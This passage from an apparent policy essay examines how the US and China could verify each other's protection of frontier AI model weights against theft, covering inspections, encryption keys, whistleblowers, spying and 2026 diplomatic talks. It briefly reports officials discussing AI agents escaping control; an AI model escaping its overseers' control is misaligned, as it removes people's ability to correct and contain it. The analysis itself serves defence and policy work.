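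The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. This threshold makes sense for training, but storing a copy of the weights takes no AI chips, and eight modern ones are enough to run some very large models. A thief, or a developer with an unregistered copy, would be far below the threshold. Baker and colleagues want the checks to keep models, data and code confidential, but inspections that did so wouldn't establish that the developer's other systems are secure.

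A 2025 report from Oxford University proposes a data centre that both states verify jointly. In principle, officials from each side could examine the machines before installation, guard the building together and approve the software. They could then check claims about any model they ran there. Because both states would know the building's defences from the start, it could also provide good evidence about theft, though only for the copy of the model inside.

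| Proposal | What it would check about training and use | What it would establish about theft |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Where the chips are, whether they run a large training job, whether a test used the right model | Very little, apart from limits on outgoing data |
| Baker and colleagues | Whether declared work is as claimed, and whether large undeclared work exists | Very little about stored copies; staff interviews could cover them |
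| Oxford's joint data centre | Models that run in the building | How well the building protects the copies inside it |

### The inspector as a possible thief

An inspector who checks how well a developer protects its weights from theft would learn which firewall it uses, which employees can export the weights and which alarm takes longest to get a response. An intelligence service planning a theft would want the same information. An inspector who only counts the developer's chips doesn't need it.

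Some arguments for talks between the two countries help explain this worry. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued a dialogue on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official could read this as a reason to keep American inspectors out. On the American side, Senator Richard Blumenthal, quoted in Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?*, thought even a dialogue was likely to involve intellectual property theft.

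Even a small advantage gained from inspections could matter over repeated attempts to steal a developer's model weights. If it raised a rival intelligence service's chance of success from one to three per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would rise from about 10 to 26 per cent. The developer might also become safer against criminals, because inspectors had made it fix its weaknesses. But it would accept that trade-off only if it feared criminals more than the inspectors' government, and a leading American developer probably doesn't.

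China has a stronger motive to steal models than the United States does. In *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Brown (2026) reports that Bessent described many Chinese models as perhaps 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American ones and available anywhere in the world. Nobody needs to steal a model that its developer gives away, so inspections in China would matter only for models that developers keep closed or haven't released yet. American developers keep the weights of their best models secret, so Washington could reasonably complain that it would be exposing more than it could learn.

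The harm depends largely on what the inspectors look at. In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Some protections for weights meet this standard. A thief who knows that a cable can carry only one megabit per second still can't send data through it any faster. Other protections are weaker if an attacker knows details such as where the cameras are, who the administrators are and which software the company hasn't updated. Two rivals could start by inspecting only the protections that meet Kerckhoffs's standard and leave the others to each developer's own auditors. They would get less evidence, but the inspected party would lose very little by providing it.

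### Limiting what the inspectors learn

The two governments could choose the inspectors jointly, as they could choose an auditor. This would keep out known intelligence officers but not people whom a spy agency recruits later. Even an international team might be infiltrated. In the 1990s, American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to place equipment that eavesdropped on the Iraqi military, according to press reports from 1999. The inspectors came from many countries, and the UN leadership reportedly did not know about the operation. A developer would have to assume that someone on even a carefully chosen team might be working for a thief.

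Inspectors could instead give only yes-or-no answers, as an auditor might to a foreign government. Together, the answers could still reveal a lot, since twenty well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. The governments would therefore have to fix the list of questions in advance and forbid follow-ups.

A "no" is also useful to a thief, since it identifies a developer worth attacking. The inspectors could give the developer time to fix the problem before reporting, but a late report would then be as revealing as a "no". The governments could avoid this by releasing all results on a fixed date every three months, but the verifying state might then wait up to three months to hear about a serious weakness. The inspectors would still know the details, so limiting their reports to short answers only helps if the inspectors can keep those details secret.

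Auditors from a third country, such as Switzerland or Singapore, would have less reason to steal for either side. However, both powers can pressure a smaller country, and either could try to hack its audit office. The third country might also want the models for itself. Its auditors would be most useful for questions whose answers would do little damage if leaked, such as whether the limit on outgoing data is in place.

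The third country could also host the joint data centre from the Oxford proposal. Trump seems to have ruled this out for American companies, at least for now. KJZZ reports that after his trip to Asia in November 2026, he said the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad.

Inspecting a facility before it holds any model weights would protect secrets best. Once the developer finishes the building, inspectors spend weeks there opening the machines, measuring the cables and testing the approval software with dummy files. After they leave, the developer changes every password and key before loading the weights. On later visits, the inspectors check only that their seals are intact and that the connections to the outside haven't changed.

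The method relies on the building staying the same, but a host government could replace a machine between visits and forge the seals. Attestation would help detect new software but is vulnerable to a host with physical access. The developer would worry that inspectors could hide a listening device or a tampered part in the empty building. Each side might want to search the building after the other had left. Even so, an empty facility gives inspectors a better chance than the other methods do of examining real defences without going near real weights. It seems the most promising starting point for rivals, though only for new buildings.

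### Undeclared copies

Everything so far assumes that the inspectors know where to go. A developer could let them into its new storage building while a research team kept another copy on an old cluster, perhaps without telling its managers.

Random selection is of limited use. If a site has 200 storage servers and one holds an undeclared copy, inspectors who choose 20 have a one in ten chance of picking that server. They would have to search 190 for a 95 per cent chance. Both figures assume that the copy is at the site and that nobody moves it during the search.

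A hidden site for storing weights would also be harder to find than a hidden site for training. A large data centre needs a lot of power and cooling, which satellites and electricity records may reveal. Scher and Thiergart still doubt that inspectors could reliably find secret data centres, and would rather track AI chips from the few factories that make them. But storing a terabyte of weights requires only an ordinary drive, which a criminal group can buy anywhere.

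The two states could track decryption keys instead of copies of the model weights. The developer would encrypt the weights as soon as training ended and keep the keys in a small number of physical modules, which inspectors would count and seal. The inspectors wouldn't need to find every encrypted backup, because a backup would be useless without a key. This arrangement doesn't account for unencrypted copies made during training, so the inspectors would want it in place before training began.

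### Employees who report a hidden copy

An engineer may know about a copy that no inspector could find. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple, and states could set them up without new technology. How well the programmes work depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal those people are.

Whistleblowers are much more likely to expose secret training than secret copies, because more people know about the training. If everyone who knew about a violation had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others, a hidden training run involving 200 people would have a 98 per cent chance of coming to light within a year, compared with 4 per cent for a hidden copy that only two administrators knew about.

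The engineer would also take a serious legal risk. In the United States it can be a crime to pass a company's trade secrets to someone working for a foreign government. China's anti-espionage law covers documents and data related to national security, and officials could easily decide that this includes a leading developer's defences. Both governments would have to change or waive such laws for reports to the inspectors, and engineers would have to trust that they were protected. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the programmes narrow and confidential. For weights, that could mean letting staff report that an undeclared copy exists but not how the developer protects it.

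Interviews don't require anyone to come forward. Inspectors can ask six administrators separately how they make backups, then check their answers for contradictions. If a host official insisted on being in the room, the administrators would probably all give the same answer.

### Intelligence gathering as one-sided verification

A state that can't get an agreement can still spy, which was an accepted method of verification in the Cold War. The 1972 arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on "national technical means", mainly satellites that photographed missile sites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

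Satellite images could reveal a large new data centre, but not who has permission to copy a file. To learn that, an intelligence agency would have to recruit an employee or break into the developer's network. The developer couldn't tell whether such a break-in was the first stage of a theft, and it might well be, so no government would promise not to interfere with it.

An intelligence agency that reached a developer's model weights would have proved that the developer can't resist an attacker as capable as the agency. An agency that had tried for years and failed might have better evidence of resistance to theft than any red-team exercise could provide, because it would have used its best methods. But it could hardly publish the result, and it couldn't be sure that another country's agency would fail too.

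Spies can also watch the likely thieves. If an agency already reads a criminal group's messages, it may notice when the group offers a Chinese model's weights for sale. This is less provocative than breaking into the developer. But it reveals a theft only after the fact, and it doesn't help the agency judge how well the developer protects its next model.

One drawback of intelligence, according to Baker and colleagues, is that third parties find it hard to verify. If Washington accused a Chinese developer of poor security, Beijing could deny it, and Washington might have to reveal a valuable source to prove its case. Intelligence is therefore more useful for deciding where to send inspectors than for replacing them.

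### What the two governments are discussing

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu (2026), *US can hold AI talks with China*). This is the closest either government has publicly come to putting security against theft on the agenda. But a criminal can also get hold of a model without stealing it, by opening an account or downloading a free one. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* describes the protocol's aim as keeping non-state actors from exploiting the models, which mostly concerns use rather than theft.

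The later talks moved further from theft. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. Brown reports that Bessent told Axios they had discussed AI agents escaping control and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks.

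Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on the incident channel at their Washington summit that week, along with a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Trump also told reporters that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A president with that view would be unlikely to invite Chinese inspectors into an American developer.

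In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention inspections or the protection of models. Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

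Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA did not find this in the written statements, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. If they haven't worked out how to verify a promise that both presidents support, they are probably far from letting each other inspect the security of their most valuable companies.

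Researchers have made more progress. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese and Western academics published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on what the United States and China could and couldn't verify about each other's AI. It draws on past cooperation between the two countries.

The two governments could add stolen weights to the incidents they report through the agreed channel, much as Japan must tell the United States if it loses an American secret. If criminals copied a model from a developer in Hangzhou, China would tell the United States which model they took and roughly when, so that American hospitals and banks could prepare. China wouldn't have to describe the developer's defences or admit inspectors. The United States would still depend on the developer noticing the theft and on China being willing to report it.
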